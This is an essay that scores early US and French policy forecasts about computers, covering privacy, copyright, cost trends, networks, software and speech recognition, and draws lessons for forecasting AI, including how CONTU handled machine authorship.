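# What early policy forecasts about computers got right and wrong, and what they teach about forecasting AI

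## The commissions, and how their forecasts can be scored

From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, governments in the United States and France asked panels of experts to work out how computers would affect their societies. The panels looked at the price and spread of the machines, who would own what people made with them, the jobs of office workers, and the files that agencies and companies kept on citizens. Much of what they wrote was policy forecasting, meaning statements about the future that a government body makes or commissions to guide a decision. These forecasts are now thirty to fifty years old, so we can check them against events. Governments today want forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), and the older ones show which kinds of reasoning held up last time.

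### The bodies

Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), set up the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, which first met in the spring of 1972. He asked it what harm computer records on people could cause, which safeguards and remedies would help, and what to do about the growing use of the Social Security number. The committee could only advise. In its report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), the members admit that most of them probably began with no sense of urgency, and that their views shifted as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

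The Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies' files about individuals, created the Privacy Protection Study Commission. Its seven members started work in June 1975 and had to decide how far the act's rules should extend to other governments and to private companies. Their July 1977 report made 162 recommendations. Some 200 bills drew on them, but Congress did not enact the recommendations (Relyea, *Privacy Protection*, 2004).

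Congress had been working since 1955 to replace the 1909 copyright law, and by 1967 it was clear that a proper study of computers would delay the whole bill. It therefore assigned the questions of computers and photocopying to the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Congress created CONTU on 31 December 1974 with a three-year term, then added seven months because the President had taken that long to name the members. The new copyright act passed in 1976, and CONTU's *Final Report* followed in 1978. The act's drafters had deliberately left computers aside in anticipation of the report, which gave CONTU's advice unusual weight.

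In December 1976, instead of appointing a commission, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Simon Nora, an inspector general of finance, to report on how French society should be computerized. Nora and a colleague, Alain Minc, delivered the report in January 1978, and it became a best-seller. In the covering letter, which opens the English edition, *The Computerization of Society* (1980), Nora argued that experts writing separately could be franker than members of a formal commission. He also conceded that this approach left out subjects that had interested none of the volunteers.

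The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress, which founded it in October 1972 to supply "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technology. One motive was rivalry with the executive branch. Members complained that their expert testimony came largely from the agencies whose programmes they were supposed to judge. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in the 1972 debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. Its reports set out options but did not recommend one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995.

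Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge, argued that OTA duplicated what other congressional agencies did, though in the same debate he called its service invaluable. The office had already drawn complaints because some studies took 18 months or more and arrived after Congress had decided the matter. Conservative critics also thought it biased, especially after its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile-defence plan. Congress never repealed OTA's founding statute, so the office still exists in law without a budget. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out.

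The National Commission for Employment Policy advised the President and Congress on job training. It grew out of a 1962 advisory committee, became independent of the Labor Department in 1978, and closed in the same year as OTA. Computers were one of many subjects it covered. *Computers in the workplace* (1986) was the nineteenth in its series of reports.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the last of the group, is a permanent statistical agency that publishes forecasts on a regular schedule. It started an occupational outlook service in 1940 and published the first *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a career guide, in 1949. It later added numerical projections, which are figures for a future year based on stated assumptions, usually that trends will continue. The first set covered 1960 to 1970 and gave figures only for broad groups of occupations; detailed projections followed in 1966 (Bureau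 of Labor Statistics, 1999). The Bureau published new projections every two years until 2019 and has published them every year since, according to the history of its *Employment Projections* programme. It also measures how accurate its old projections were (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2018), which none of the commissions lasted long enough to do.

The American panels shared members. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, chaired the HEW committee and then became vice chairman of the privacy commission. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, sat on the HEW committee and on CONTU. Agreement among these panels is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common.

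### Why they forecast, often without saying so

These bodies made forecasts because someone had to make a decision whose effects would last for years. The Bureau is the clearest example. In 1938 a federal committee on education complained that nobody could advise young people with any assurance about their prospects in different occupations, and that schools were adding courses without regard to the jobs available. Training takes years, so useful advice has to look years ahead. In *The early history of the Occupational Outlook Handbook*, Goldstein (1999), a former associate commissioner of the Bureau, recalls how uneasy this made an agency proud of its statistics. He calls long-term prediction "an art better developed among tarot card readers than among economists". Wartime work pushed the forecasting project aside until 1944, when the Veterans Administration asked for help. After the First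 World War, critics had accused the government of training veterans for jobs without checking whether the jobs existed.

The 1909 copyright law covered an even longer period. With only a few amendments, it was still in force when radio, television, tape recorders and computers arrived, though its drafters had none of them in mind. Anyone who writes a statute that lasts so long is making assumptions about future machines.

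Those assumptions seldom look like forecasts. CONTU concluded that works people create with the help of computers deserved copyright if they were original works of authorship under the 1976 act, and added, "Consequently no amendment is needed." That sentence is an implied forecast, a prediction contained in a recommendation, even though it has no date or future tense. It is right only if things stay as they are.

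Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, treat a statement as a prediction if believing it changes what a person expects to see. Someone who believed CONTU in 1978 would have expected the existing wording of copyright law to keep settling who owned computer-made works, while a doubter would have expected disputes it couldn't settle.

CONTU asked Congress to periodically review any legislation enacted as a result of its recommendations "in the light of continuing technological change". It recommended no legislation on computer-made works, so, read strictly, the request did not cover them, and advice not to legislate can easily go unreviewed in this way.

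### Five tests

An invented case shows how to score such a forecast. Suppose that in 1980 a postal ministry's advisers predict that electronic mail will halve the number of letters by 1990 because companies will stop posting invoices, so they advise the ministry not to build new sorting halls. Letters then fall by a tenth by 1990 and don't halve until 2005, because households give up letters while companies go on posting invoices. The old halls can handle the mail throughout this period.

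The advisers correctly forecast that the number of letters would fall, but it fell by a tenth instead of a half, and their date was off by fifteen years. Their reason was also wrong, since the invoices kept coming. Their advice was still good, because it saved the ministry the cost of halls it would never have filled. Scoring the forecast only as "right" or "wrong" would leave out nearly all of this.

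Size and date should be scored separately to distinguish a forecast that came true late from one that never came true, which would have looked the same in 1990. The reason matters most to anyone who wants to borrow the method, because advisers who reach the right answer for the wrong reason have shown little besides luck. The advice needs its own score because a policy forecast is meant to guide a decision. As OTA's slower studies show, even a correct forecast cannot do that if it reaches Congress after the vote.

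In 1974 the White House budget office estimated that the Privacy Act would cost $200 million to $300 million a year to run over its first four or five years, plus $100 million to start up. In 1977 it put the first year's operating cost at $36.6 million and the start-up cost in the nine months before the act took effect at $29.5 million. Judging by the first year, the yearly estimate was between five and eight times too high. The Privacy Protection Study Commission, in *The Privacy Act of 1974* (1977), concluded that agencies' fears about cost and floods of requests had mostly been unwarranted.

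The reason is harder to score. The same commissioners found that agencies had used the law's flexibility against its spirit. The act covered only files that an agency retrieved by a person's name or identifier. The Interior Department, for example, filed job candidates recommended by members of Congress under the members' names, which legally kept those files outside the act. Such practices suggest that part of the saving came from agencies doing less than the budget office had assumed, and the commissioners warned that a stricter law would cost dramatically more. An estimate can therefore be too high even if the forecaster correctly judged the cost of the work they expected.

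### Where scoring goes wrong

People who know an outcome tend to believe it was obvious and to misremember their own predictions as better than they were, which is called hindsight bias. To avoid it, Armstrong and colleagues propose judging a prediction as it was written, by what anyone could have known at the time, and ignoring the author's later explanations. They apply this to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language. Given what was known in 1955, the plan was careful and the organisers were as expert as anyone alive. Its main fault was that it expressed so little doubt.

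Their own verdict now needs rechecking, because a score holds only for the date on which it was made. They called the Dartmouth predictions very wrong, partly because nobody had completed the tasks by the time they were writing. Language models have since made that part of the judgement out of date. The summer timetable was still badly wrong, but the belief that machines could be made to use language looks much better than it did in 2013.

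Some forecasts are too vague to score. Nora and Minc wrote that computers might be responsible for a "real upheaval of civilization" over the long term, which no event could show to be false. They also wrote that computing would become as indispensable to society as electricity. That claim could have turned out wrong, though they gave no year for it. Nora told the President that some of his material was operational and some could only support speculation about the distant future. The fair approach is to score the checkable claims and leave the rest unscored, with no credit for sounding prophetic.

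Scoring only the reports people remember would leave out both good and bad ones. In 1982 the French government received another report on the same subject, by Philippe Lemoine. It urged the state to start from what users needed and to put software and services ahead of equipment, advice that would score respectably today. Carré (1991) writes in *Renouvellement de perspective en matière de politique d'informatisation* that the public barely noticed it and officials mostly ignored it, while Nora and Minc's report became the obligatory reference. Other forgotten reports were less sound. The Théry report of 1994 proposed a national fibre network under France Telecom and dismissed the internet model as inadequate because it had no way of charging for services. It forecast that jobs in telecommunications and related services would double from 300,000 to 600,000 by 2005. Weygand (2004) writes in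 *The State and "the Information Society"* that almost nothing of the report survived except its title.

A collection of famous forecasts is a biased sample, because people remember the strikingly right and the absurdly wrong and forget the rest. The bias can make forecasters look better or worse than they were. Choosing a forecaster first and then including everything it published protects against this bias. The Bureau's projections suit this method well because it publishes them on a schedule, whether or not they attract interest.

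Warnings are the hardest forecasts to score because they can be self-defeating, meaning that they lead people to prevent what they warn of. The HEW committee's report was meant to work this way. It warned that computers were making it easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems, and it included a code of safeguards. If the feared abuses then don't appear, a careless scorer would count the warning as a false alarm, even though it may have prevented them. But any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can also claim to have prevented it.

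The warning can be scored if it is read as a forecast of what would happen without safeguards, and then checked against places that had none. The HEW committee wanted its code to cover all automated systems of personal data, but the Privacy Act covered only federal agencies and some of their contractors. A later attempt to include insurance and medical records failed in the last days of the 96th Congress, at the end of 1980. Federal files were therefore under the rules while much of private industry was not, which allows a natural comparison between them. The comparison is rough because insurers and government departments keep records for different purposes and would have behaved differently anyway.

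### Capability and diffusion

Many forecasters got dates wrong because they saw a successful demonstration and inferred from it when the whole economy would change. A demonstration shows capability, which is what a machine can do under test. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use, and it can lag capability by years. Engineers can measure capability in a laboratory, but diffusion also depends on prices, habits, training, law and whether the old equipment has worn out. Nora and Minc's comparison with electricity was a forecast of diffusion, and so is any claim about how many jobs will change by a given year.

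When Ford Hinrichs, the Bureau's acting commissioner, asked Congress for money to start the outlook service, he proposed bridging the two by studying which occupations the most technologically advanced plants employed, as a clue to what the rest of each industry would look like later. The method is sensible, but it assumes that the less advanced plants will come to resemble the advanced ones and that someone can estimate how long this will take. He received $40,000 for fiscal year 1940. In 1999, Goldstein still listed the changing mix of occupations within industries among the subjects that needed more research.

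## Forecasts of hardware, networks and software made from cost trends

Forecasters who know what a machine can do can also use its price to predict how widely it will spread. If it gets cheaper every year, more people will eventually be able to afford it, and a forecaster who knows the rate can estimate when. OTA's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981), which three congressional committees requested, is a clear example of this approach.

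### From cost to use

OTA started with the average cost of 100,000 calculations on large IBM computers. It fell about 500-fold, from $1.26 in 1952 to $0.0025 in 1980, or roughly 20% a year. The yearly rate of decline, calculated from OTA's figures, was uneven.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–58 | $1.26 | $0.26 | 23% |
| 1958–64 | $0.26 | $0.12 | 12% |
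| 1964–70 | $0.12 | $0.01 | 34% |
| 1970–76 | $0.01 | $0.005 | 11% |
| 1976–80 | $0.005 | $0.0025 | 16% |

OTA then predicted how falling costs would affect computer use. Denser chips were making computers smaller as well as cheaper. A desktop machine plugged into a wall socket and needed no special room or cooling, which had been a major expense of installing a computer. Complete small systems already cost about as much as a first-rate hi-fi set, so ordinary shops could sell them. OTA expected a mass market like the one for pocket calculators.

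For the 1980s, OTA used a 1977 estimate by the Privacy Protection Study Commission that computing costs would fall more than 100-fold between 1970 and 1990. OTA concluded that a million-dollar computer of the 1960s would cost less than $1,000 in the late 1980s. A hundredfold fall would only bring the price down to $10,000, so OTA's figure also depends on the steep fall in costs during the 1960s. A twelvefold drop from 1964 to 1970, followed by a hundredfold drop, gives about $830.

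A forecast should at least beat naive extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change with no further analysis. Costs in OTA's series fell only fourfold in the 1970s. Another fourfold fall in the 1980s would have put the cost of that 1964 machine's computing power at around $5,200 in 1990. OTA's figure was closer, since by the late 1980s shops were selling IBM-compatible personal computers for under $1,000 that calculated faster than a mid-sized IBM mainframe of 1964, though they handled far less data at a time. The series didn't show this drop because it tracked large IBM machines, while the collapse in price came from microprocessors.

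### Homes, offices and networks

OTA forecast that small computers would become common at home and in business during the 1980s. Census Bureau surveys found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984 and 15% in 1989, and the share did not pass half until 2000. Computers spread sooner in offices, and the share of workers who used one at work rose from about a quarter in 1984 to 37% in 1989. The forecast was roughly right for offices and about ten years early for homes. Price explains little of this gap, since households and small firms could buy the same machines. Firms had invoices and letters to process, but most households had no comparable reason to buy a computer until email and the web arrived.

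OTA expected most computers, "even small ones", to connect to a network at least part of the time by the end of the 1980s. For home computers this came true seven or eight years late. In 1997, 37% of American households had a computer and 18% had internet access at home, so about half of the households with computers were online. By August 2000, 51% had a computer and 42% had internet access, so about four in five households with computers were online. The forecast was closer for office machines, which joined local networks earlier.

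### Storage

OTA expected that electronic records would soon cost substantially less to keep than paper ones, and that even a small computer would eventually have inexpensive storage for trillions of characters. The first consumer hard disk to hold a trillion characters went on sale in 2007. OTA gave no date for the storage forecast beyond "eventually", so its timing can't be judged.

Two years after OTA's report, the National Bureau of Standards published a more exact set of prices in *Future Information Processing Technology* (1983). The bureau set computing standards for federal agencies and wanted a forecast to 1997 to help it plan that work. Consultants at Arthur D. Little wrote most of the technical part. They put the price of magnetic disks at $32 a megabyte in 1982 and forecast $2.40 to $4.80 in 1992 and $0.80 to $2.40 in 1997 (converted from thousandths of a cent per bit).

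The range for 1992 was about right. In 1997 a megabyte on an ordinary hard disk cost about ten cents, so even the bottom of the 1997 range was about eight times the actual price. The consultants had called their storage forecasts conservative.

Both groups had more trouble predicting which devices would succeed. OTA thought that bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetic spots moving along a track, might in the long run become the best choice for medium-speed storage, although it expected magnetic disks to stay ahead through the 1980s. The consultants expected bubble memory to replace disks for smaller files. Manufacturers gave up on it during the 1980s while disks kept improving. The consultants also expected a typical desktop computer to have a read-only optical disc by 1987, but CD-ROM drives became standard only around the middle of the 1990s. Buyers move to whatever storage is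 cheapest, so a price forecast can still be right if a particular device fails, unlike a forecast that names the device.

### Who would supply it

OTA expected the giant corporations IBM, AT&T, Exxon and GTE to compete for the data communication market, because it thought only large companies could raise the capital for satellites and fibre-optic lines. IBM and the insurer Aetna were backing a company called Satellite Business Systems. AT&T was preparing a network service that was already behind schedule, and Exxon, the oil company, was reputed to be planning one.

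The National Bureau of Standards noted that by 1983 Exxon was already selling some of the computer businesses it had bought. IBM and its partners sold the satellite company to MCI in the mid-1980s, and AT&T closed its service in 1986. Telephone companies, including AT&T and GTE, kept carrying much of the country's data. But only the lines needed so much capital. A newcomer could rent them and sell a service on top, as America Online did when it signed up millions of households in the 1990s.

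OTA also thought the industry's leading companies would not necessarily change drastically over ten years. Its sales figures for desktop computers were out of date almost as soon as it published them. In 1980 Tandy had sold 25% of the units, Commodore 23%, Apple 17% and IBM 2%. IBM introduced its Personal Computer in August 1981, a month before the report came out, and other manufacturers soon built their machines to match it.

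The consultants at Arthur D. Little did better on the industry as a whole. They expected the traditional makers of corporate computers to lose ground as common technical standards let customers mix equipment from different suppliers. IBM, the largest of them, lost about $8 billion in 1993. The consultants also expected the companies that sold desktop machines to be major winners, "whoever they may be". They were less successful when they named the winners.

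They forecast, for instance, that no operating system for small computers would dominate, and that a family called CP/M would keep the largest share. Their other two contenders were Unix and a system built around the Pascal programming language. The three did not include Microsoft's MS-DOS, which IBM had chosen for its Personal Computer. MS-DOS and its successor Windows took most of the market.

The forecasters also expected the network standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to win universal support eventually. The internet's protocols became the standard instead. The US military's experimental network, Arpanet, had switched to them on 1 January 1983, seven months before the forecast came out. The forecast reflected the goals of its sponsor, the National Bureau of Standards, which was helping to develop the ISO standards.

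### Videotex and Minitel

The best-known American forecast of home networks was *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, a study by the Institute for the Future, a private research organisation in California. The National Science Foundation paid for the study (Walton, 1982). Teletext sent pages of information one way, to a television set. Videotex worked both ways, over telephone or cable lines, so users could order goods and send messages.

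The study estimated that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a *New York Times* summary quoted on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium. Home internet access reached 42% of households in August 2000. The number was almost exactly right, but the internet reached people through a different kind of machine and network than videotex. Kelly asks whether such a forecast is correct or a failure. It would have been very useful to someone planning for electronic shopping, but an investor who bought a videotex company would have lost money. Knight-Ridder, a newspaper publisher, opened a videotex service in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986.

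The Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* compares the study's forecasts with what happened. The researchers foresaw that people would work and bank from home and receive music on demand. They expected news tailored to each reader's interests, and information about people's habits flowing out of their homes. They also expected regular electronic referendums and perhaps the end of the two-party system, neither of which happened. They predicted that in 1998 the service might not be in every home but would probably be in a neighbour's. That description fits, since about a quarter of Americans were online that year. Pew attributes the failure of videotex itself to slow speeds and the lack of common standards.

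The same study's forecast for two-way cable television was much less accurate. The Institute predicted that homes with the service would rise from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, according to the Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982). That required growth of about 77% a year. One reason for optimism was a federal rule that all coaxial cable systems must be capable of conversion to two-way use. Meeting the rule cost cable companies little, but converting the systems was expensive, and few companies did it in the 1980s. Cable internet service passed 10 million American subscribers in about 2002, twelve years after the forecast date.

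Like the commissions, the American forecasts shared authors and advisers. Roy Amara, the Institute's president, sat on OTA's advisory panel. Frederic Withington of Arthur D. Little sat on OTA's technology panel and then contributed much of the 1983 forecast for the National Bureau of Standards.

In France the state built the network. Nora and Minc had expected IBM to move from selling computers to running networks, partly by satellite. They urged the government to support public data networks and common standards so that no manufacturer could control access, and IBM never gained that control. The telephone administration, which had its own plans for videotex, began giving households free terminals called Minitel in the early 1980s, at first to replace the printed telephone directory. Use peaked at about 6.5 million terminals in the 1990s, and the service lasted until 2012.

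Minitel supports OTA's idea that price determines who can use a machine. The French state gave the terminals away, and households took them up years before Americans went online in large numbers. A single national standard also removed an obstacle that had held back American videotex. Gérard Théry, who ran the telephone administration when it planned Minitel, dismissed the internet in a 1994 report. His experience with Minitel, which charged users through their telephone bills, probably shaped that judgement.

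### The software bottleneck

OTA did not expect software to follow the hardware trend, because programming was labour-intensive, trained people were scarce, and their productivity was rising much more slowly than the power of the machines. It concluded that software would limit how fast new uses appeared and would become the main cost of an information system. It also judged that the software ideas behind most new uses of the 1980s already existed, and that change would come in the scale of use and in who the users were. This judgment was sound, since spreadsheets, word processors, databases and electronic mail all existed in 1981 and the 1980s mainly brought them more users.

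The bottleneck was real, but it limited computer use less than OTA's wording suggests, because a company can write a program once and sell it to millions of people. The consultants for the National Bureau of Standards saw this more clearly than OTA did, judging that ready-made software had raised programmers' productivity more than any other software trend of the previous ten years. They also forecast that after 1985 many office workers would do much of their own programming with easy-to-use tools, which fairly describes what people do with spreadsheets.

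They also foresaw that cheaper components would not reduce users' spending. They expected most component costs to fall at least tenfold, but they expected most users to spend more each year through the 1980s, after inflation, because people would find more uses for computers. A forecast that assumed a constant workload would have predicted a shrinking industry.

The same consultants thought that writing new programs was the part of data processing "least likely to be automated", because it was the most intricate, skilled and variable. They were right for the period they covered, which ended in 1997. But language models now write much of the code that programmers used to write by hand, so the intricacy of the work for people turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it would be to automate.

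OTA described the goal quite accurately. It noted that some researchers imagined users stating a problem in the language of their own field, such as law or medicine, and the computer writing the program. OTA considered the full version of this "far in the future" and expected slow progress, because human language is ambiguous and computer languages are rigid. Language models could do it for a wide range of problems about four decades later.

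### Machines that handle speech and images

OTA was more hopeful about speech and pattern recognition. Computers already had a limited ability to recognise speech, read print and detect patterns in video images, and OTA expected these abilities to improve "rapidly over the next decade". Its detailed chapter was more cautious. The best laboratory system, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, recognised 91% of sentences from several speakers. Systems for natural continuous speech were still in the laboratory, and OTA did not expect large commercial ones soon, though it noted that some experts expected a voice-driven typewriter on the market before 1990.

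Those experts were nearly right about the product. Dragon Systems began selling dictation software in 1990 for about $9,000, but users had to pause between words. Its first version for continuous speech came out in 1997 and ran on an ordinary personal computer. Most people did not talk to computers regularly until smartphones offered voice assistants, beginning with Apple's Siri in 2011, about twenty years after Dragon's first sale.

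In 1983 the consultants for the National Bureau of Standards were more doubtful. They did not expect computers to recognise unrestricted continuous speech in the 1980s and were unsure about the 1990s. In their view, computers were several orders of magnitude too slow, and the task required knowledge of context and meaning that more speed might not supply. They thought the first such systems would probably be for Japanese, whose sounds suited the methods of the time.

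Federal staff who reviewed the draft disagreed, and the editors printed their objection. The staff thought the problem might be solvable by 1990, though not yet affordably, given a few sensible limits such as a known speaker and a restricted subject. In 1988 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed a system called Sphinx that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, even from speakers it had not heard before. The staff were right about when the technology would work in a laboratory, but the consultants were closer on when people could buy it. The 1997 software was for English.

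The consultants also ruled out fully automatic image recognition before 1997, except for images designed to be easy to read, such as standard printed characters. That was broadly right, because general image recognition improved sharply only after 2012. They were too optimistic about "knowledge-based" systems, which apply rules gathered from human experts. They expected fairly general ones to become commercially important by the early 1990s, perhaps running on specialised hardware. Companies bought many of these systems in the 1980s, but the market for the specialised machines collapsed in 1987 and interest faded.

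These forecasts were most reliable when they predicted availability from cost. The forecasters had decades of price data, and falling prices attract buyers whoever makes the product. The cost data did not show which company would win, or whether people would go online through a television set or a computer, and the forecasters filled those gaps with the companies and devices they already knew. For speech recognition they had only one data point, a score of 91% on 1,011 words, which showed neither the rate of improvement nor how far away ordinary conversation was.

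## The copyright commission on whether a machine can be an author

In 1974, Congress asked CONTU, the copyright commission, who should own a work that someone makes with a computer, or that a computer makes by itself. CONTU compared the computer to older tools such as the camera, whose place in copyright law the courts had already settled. Its answer combined a legal forecast, that copyright would go on protecting only what human beings create, with a factual one, that computers would go on doing only what people directed them to do.

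### How CONTU reached "no special problem"

The US Copyright Office raised the question before the commission existed. In the office's annual report for 1965, its head, the Register of Copyrights, asked whether works that came out of computers still had human authors, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or whether the machine had conceived and carried out the work itself. In 1973 the office wrote into its rulebook that a work must owe its origin to a human agent. This rule, known as the human authorship requirement, limits copyright to what a human being created.

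CONTU began its 1978 chapter on "new works" by stating that artificial intelligence that could create works independently had "not yet come to pass". Someone had suggested to the commission that such a development was "too speculative to consider at this time". CONTU therefore saw no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship to anything. "The computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument," it wrote. In its view, the machine works only when a human activates it, directly or indirectly, and then does "only what it is directed to do".

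CONTU then described how people were using computers at the time. Artists used them to select and organise lines and colours, and animators to fill in frames. Analysts used them to turn raw economic data into forecasts. Composers used programs to select notes and arrange them into pieces. In every case, CONTU argued, the result came from the data, the program and the "direct discretionary intervention of a human".

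American courts require very little creativity from an author. CONTU quoted a 1951 appeals court opinion that required only something more than a "merely trivial" variation on what already existed. The commission concluded that copyright protection depends on "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced", whatever device the person uses. The statement "2 + 2 = 4" fails this test whether someone writes it in pencil or prints it from a computer.

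That left the question of which human is the author. CONTU thought the "obvious" answer was the person who uses the computer, and it saw little difficulty with rival claims. When several people work on a statistical table, they usually share an employer, whom the law treats as the author. Someone who owns the program or the data is like a novelist whose book is translated. The translator needs the novelist's permission, but that doesn't make the novelist the author of the translation.

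CONTU concluded that "no special problem exists" and that Congress did not need to act "at this time".

CONTU held that a work needs human creative effort, and also that the user of the computer is its author. These statements give the same answer as long as the machine adds nothing of its own. Someone who writes a novel on a computer supplies the creative effort and is plainly the author. But a person who asks a machine for a novel may have put very little creative effort into the book, even though they used the computer, so the two statements can conflict. CONTU never had to choose between them because it had already decided that no machine added anything of its own.

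One of CONTU's own examples might have led it to question its approach. In a footnote on computer music, it cited a 1959 book by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, who had composed a string quartet by having a computer generate random notes and reject the ones that broke their rules. They wrote the rules, but nobody chose the notes. The Copyright Office had already encountered this problem. Its music examiners asked for details about any piece an applicant had composed with a computer, and registered it only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control" over its production. CONTU cited this practice in support of its own approach, but such a test is useful only if some people who use computers have too little control to pass it.

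CONTU advised no change for computer-made works, but it wrote that computer science promised changes in how authors work that "cannot be predicted with any certainty". It asked Congress and the Copyright Office to monitor the matter continuously, and asked the office to report to Congress if computers raised questions that needed legislation. This request covered computer-made works and was separate from CONTU's general call for periodic reviews of new legislation.

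### The letter behind "too speculative"

CONTU cited a letter of February 1978 from John McCarthy as the source of the suggestion that creative machines were "too speculative to consider". McCarthy directed Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory and had helped to organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. An archive of the laboratory's computer files holds *Comments on Ownership of Computer Created Works* (Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 1978), a letter that McCarthy wrote on 8 February 1978 to a senior CONTU attorney, who had asked for his comments on a staff paper of that title. The letter does not contain the phrase "too speculative", and McCarthy did not decline to consider the subject.

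McCarthy wrote that, in his expert opinion, "machines can in principle be creative". He added that this depended on a good definition of creativity, which his field did not yet have. He saw "no convincing claim" that any existing machine or program was significantly creative.

The last point supports CONTU's description of 1978, but the first does not fit its summary. An expert who calls a development too speculative to consider is advising a commission to leave it alone. McCarthy instead said that creative machines were possible but had not arrived, and a commission that took this seriously would have asked what the law should do when they did.

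McCarthy thought that copyright law should not ask about creativity at all, because its purpose was to encourage people to produce works and make them available. He imagined someone who re-sorts the telephone directory by number every month, using a public program and rented computer time. Although this person contributes no creativity, they pay for the computing, storage and advertising, and McCarthy thought the law should protect the result from copying. Otherwise, he warned, people would add "spurious creativity" to their files and then go to court over whether it was genuine. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view of creativity in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a case about an ordinary telephone directory. It held that copyright requires some minimal creativity and that the white pages lacked it.

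CONTU may still have reported McCarthy accurately. Its footnote gives only a name and a month, and he may have written a second letter. Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU*, an online collection of the commission's records, has transcripts of 22 of its 23 meetings. The list of witnesses includes Joseph Weizenbaum, another computer scientist whom CONTU consulted, but not McCarthy. The commissioners discussed the new-works report in April 1978, so the transcript of that meeting is the most likely place to find evidence of another letter.

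McCarthy also found the staff paper's arguments cogent and told the attorney he was relieved that CONTU seemed to be doing a good job. If the letter of 8 February is the one CONTU meant, the most likely explanation is that someone shortened a two-part answer and left out the part about the future.

### Other forecasts, 1986 to 1991

OTA disagreed with CONTU eight years later. *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986) called it misleading to think of programs as "inert tools of creation" like cameras and typewriters. It pointed out that some programs could already write summaries of articles, and that such a summary could have counted as an original work of authorship if a person had written it. OTA considered it an open question whether a computer could be a co-creator.

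To show why this mattered, OTA made up a lawsuit over a program called Minstrel. The program picks random notes and arranges them into pieces according to its programmer's rules. A composer picks his favorite piece and improves it, and the program then builds his changes into its rules, so that later pieces reflect his taste. The composer licenses the finished music to a record company. OTA asked whether the author was the composer, the programmer or the program, and did not think existing law gave a clear answer.

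OTA also forecast when the question would become pressing. Courts could wait for a while because only pioneering artists had the necessary computing power, but the legislature or the courts would have to act as the techniques became cheaper and more widely available. OTA gave no date, but it identified the right cause. It was less accurate about who would be in dispute. It expected programmers and users to compete for rights in the output, but the leading disputes have been between users and the Copyright Office over whether anyone owns the output at all. The makers of the models have shown little interest in claiming it. OpenAI told a British government consultation that it does not claim copyright in what its models generate.

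In Britain, Parliament legislated for the case that CONTU had thought too remote to consider. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm RPC, quotes the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 as covering works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) of the act treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for such a work as its author. Parliament took this step even though CONTU had counted a British committee of 1977 among those who agreed with its approach. It did not have to predict when machines would create such works, since the rule would apply whenever they did. The rule also came close to McCarthy's idea of rewarding the person who organises the work, creative or not.

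Not all later experts moved away from CONTU. In 1991 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, held a symposium on artificial intelligence at Stanford. Two New York lawyers, Goldberg and Carson (1991), argued there in *Copyright Protection for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI systems should have no more trouble getting copyright than ordinary computer programs. They were discussing protection for the systems themselves, which is a different question from who owns their output.

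Goldberg and Carson based their argument on the systems listed in WIPO's programme, which were expert systems (built from rules that specialists supply), perception systems and natural-language systems. They reasoned that each consisted of programs and databases that people had written or compiled. In a footnote they set aside neural networks, which learn from examples. They cited another speaker, Johnson-Laird, who had called such networks "perhaps too trivial" to consider and expected them to approach the intelligence of a bumblebee within ten years. They took this as a sign that neural networks would be of limited practical use for the foreseeable future.

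The bumblebee forecast covered only ten years, and it was not absurd as a statement about 2000. The lawyers mistakenly treated this ten-year estimate of capability as a judgement about the foreseeable future, so they left out neural networks, the method that would cause the trouble and the basis of today's text and image generators. Johnson-Laird had been more worried about the law than they were, and had called his article "Neural Networks: The Next Intellectual Property Nightmare?"

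### How the factual forecast failed

Williamson (2026) writes in *AI and Copyright* that a user can now ask ChatGPT for a short story, a graphic or a song and within seconds get something that looks like an original work. Image generators show most clearly why the comparison with a typewriter no longer works. The user types a description, and the model typically starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that fits the words. The same description with different noise gives a different picture. The user has chosen the subject and perhaps the style, but neither the user nor the programmers have decided where the figures stand, how the light falls or what the faces look like.

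CONTU's sentence can still be defended as literally true. A computer running an image generator carries out its calculations exactly as instructed, and a person still has to start it, at least indirectly. But CONTU used the sentence to show that the author was always human, and that depends on whether a person determined the words or the picture. Someone who writes only a short prompt determines a small part of either.

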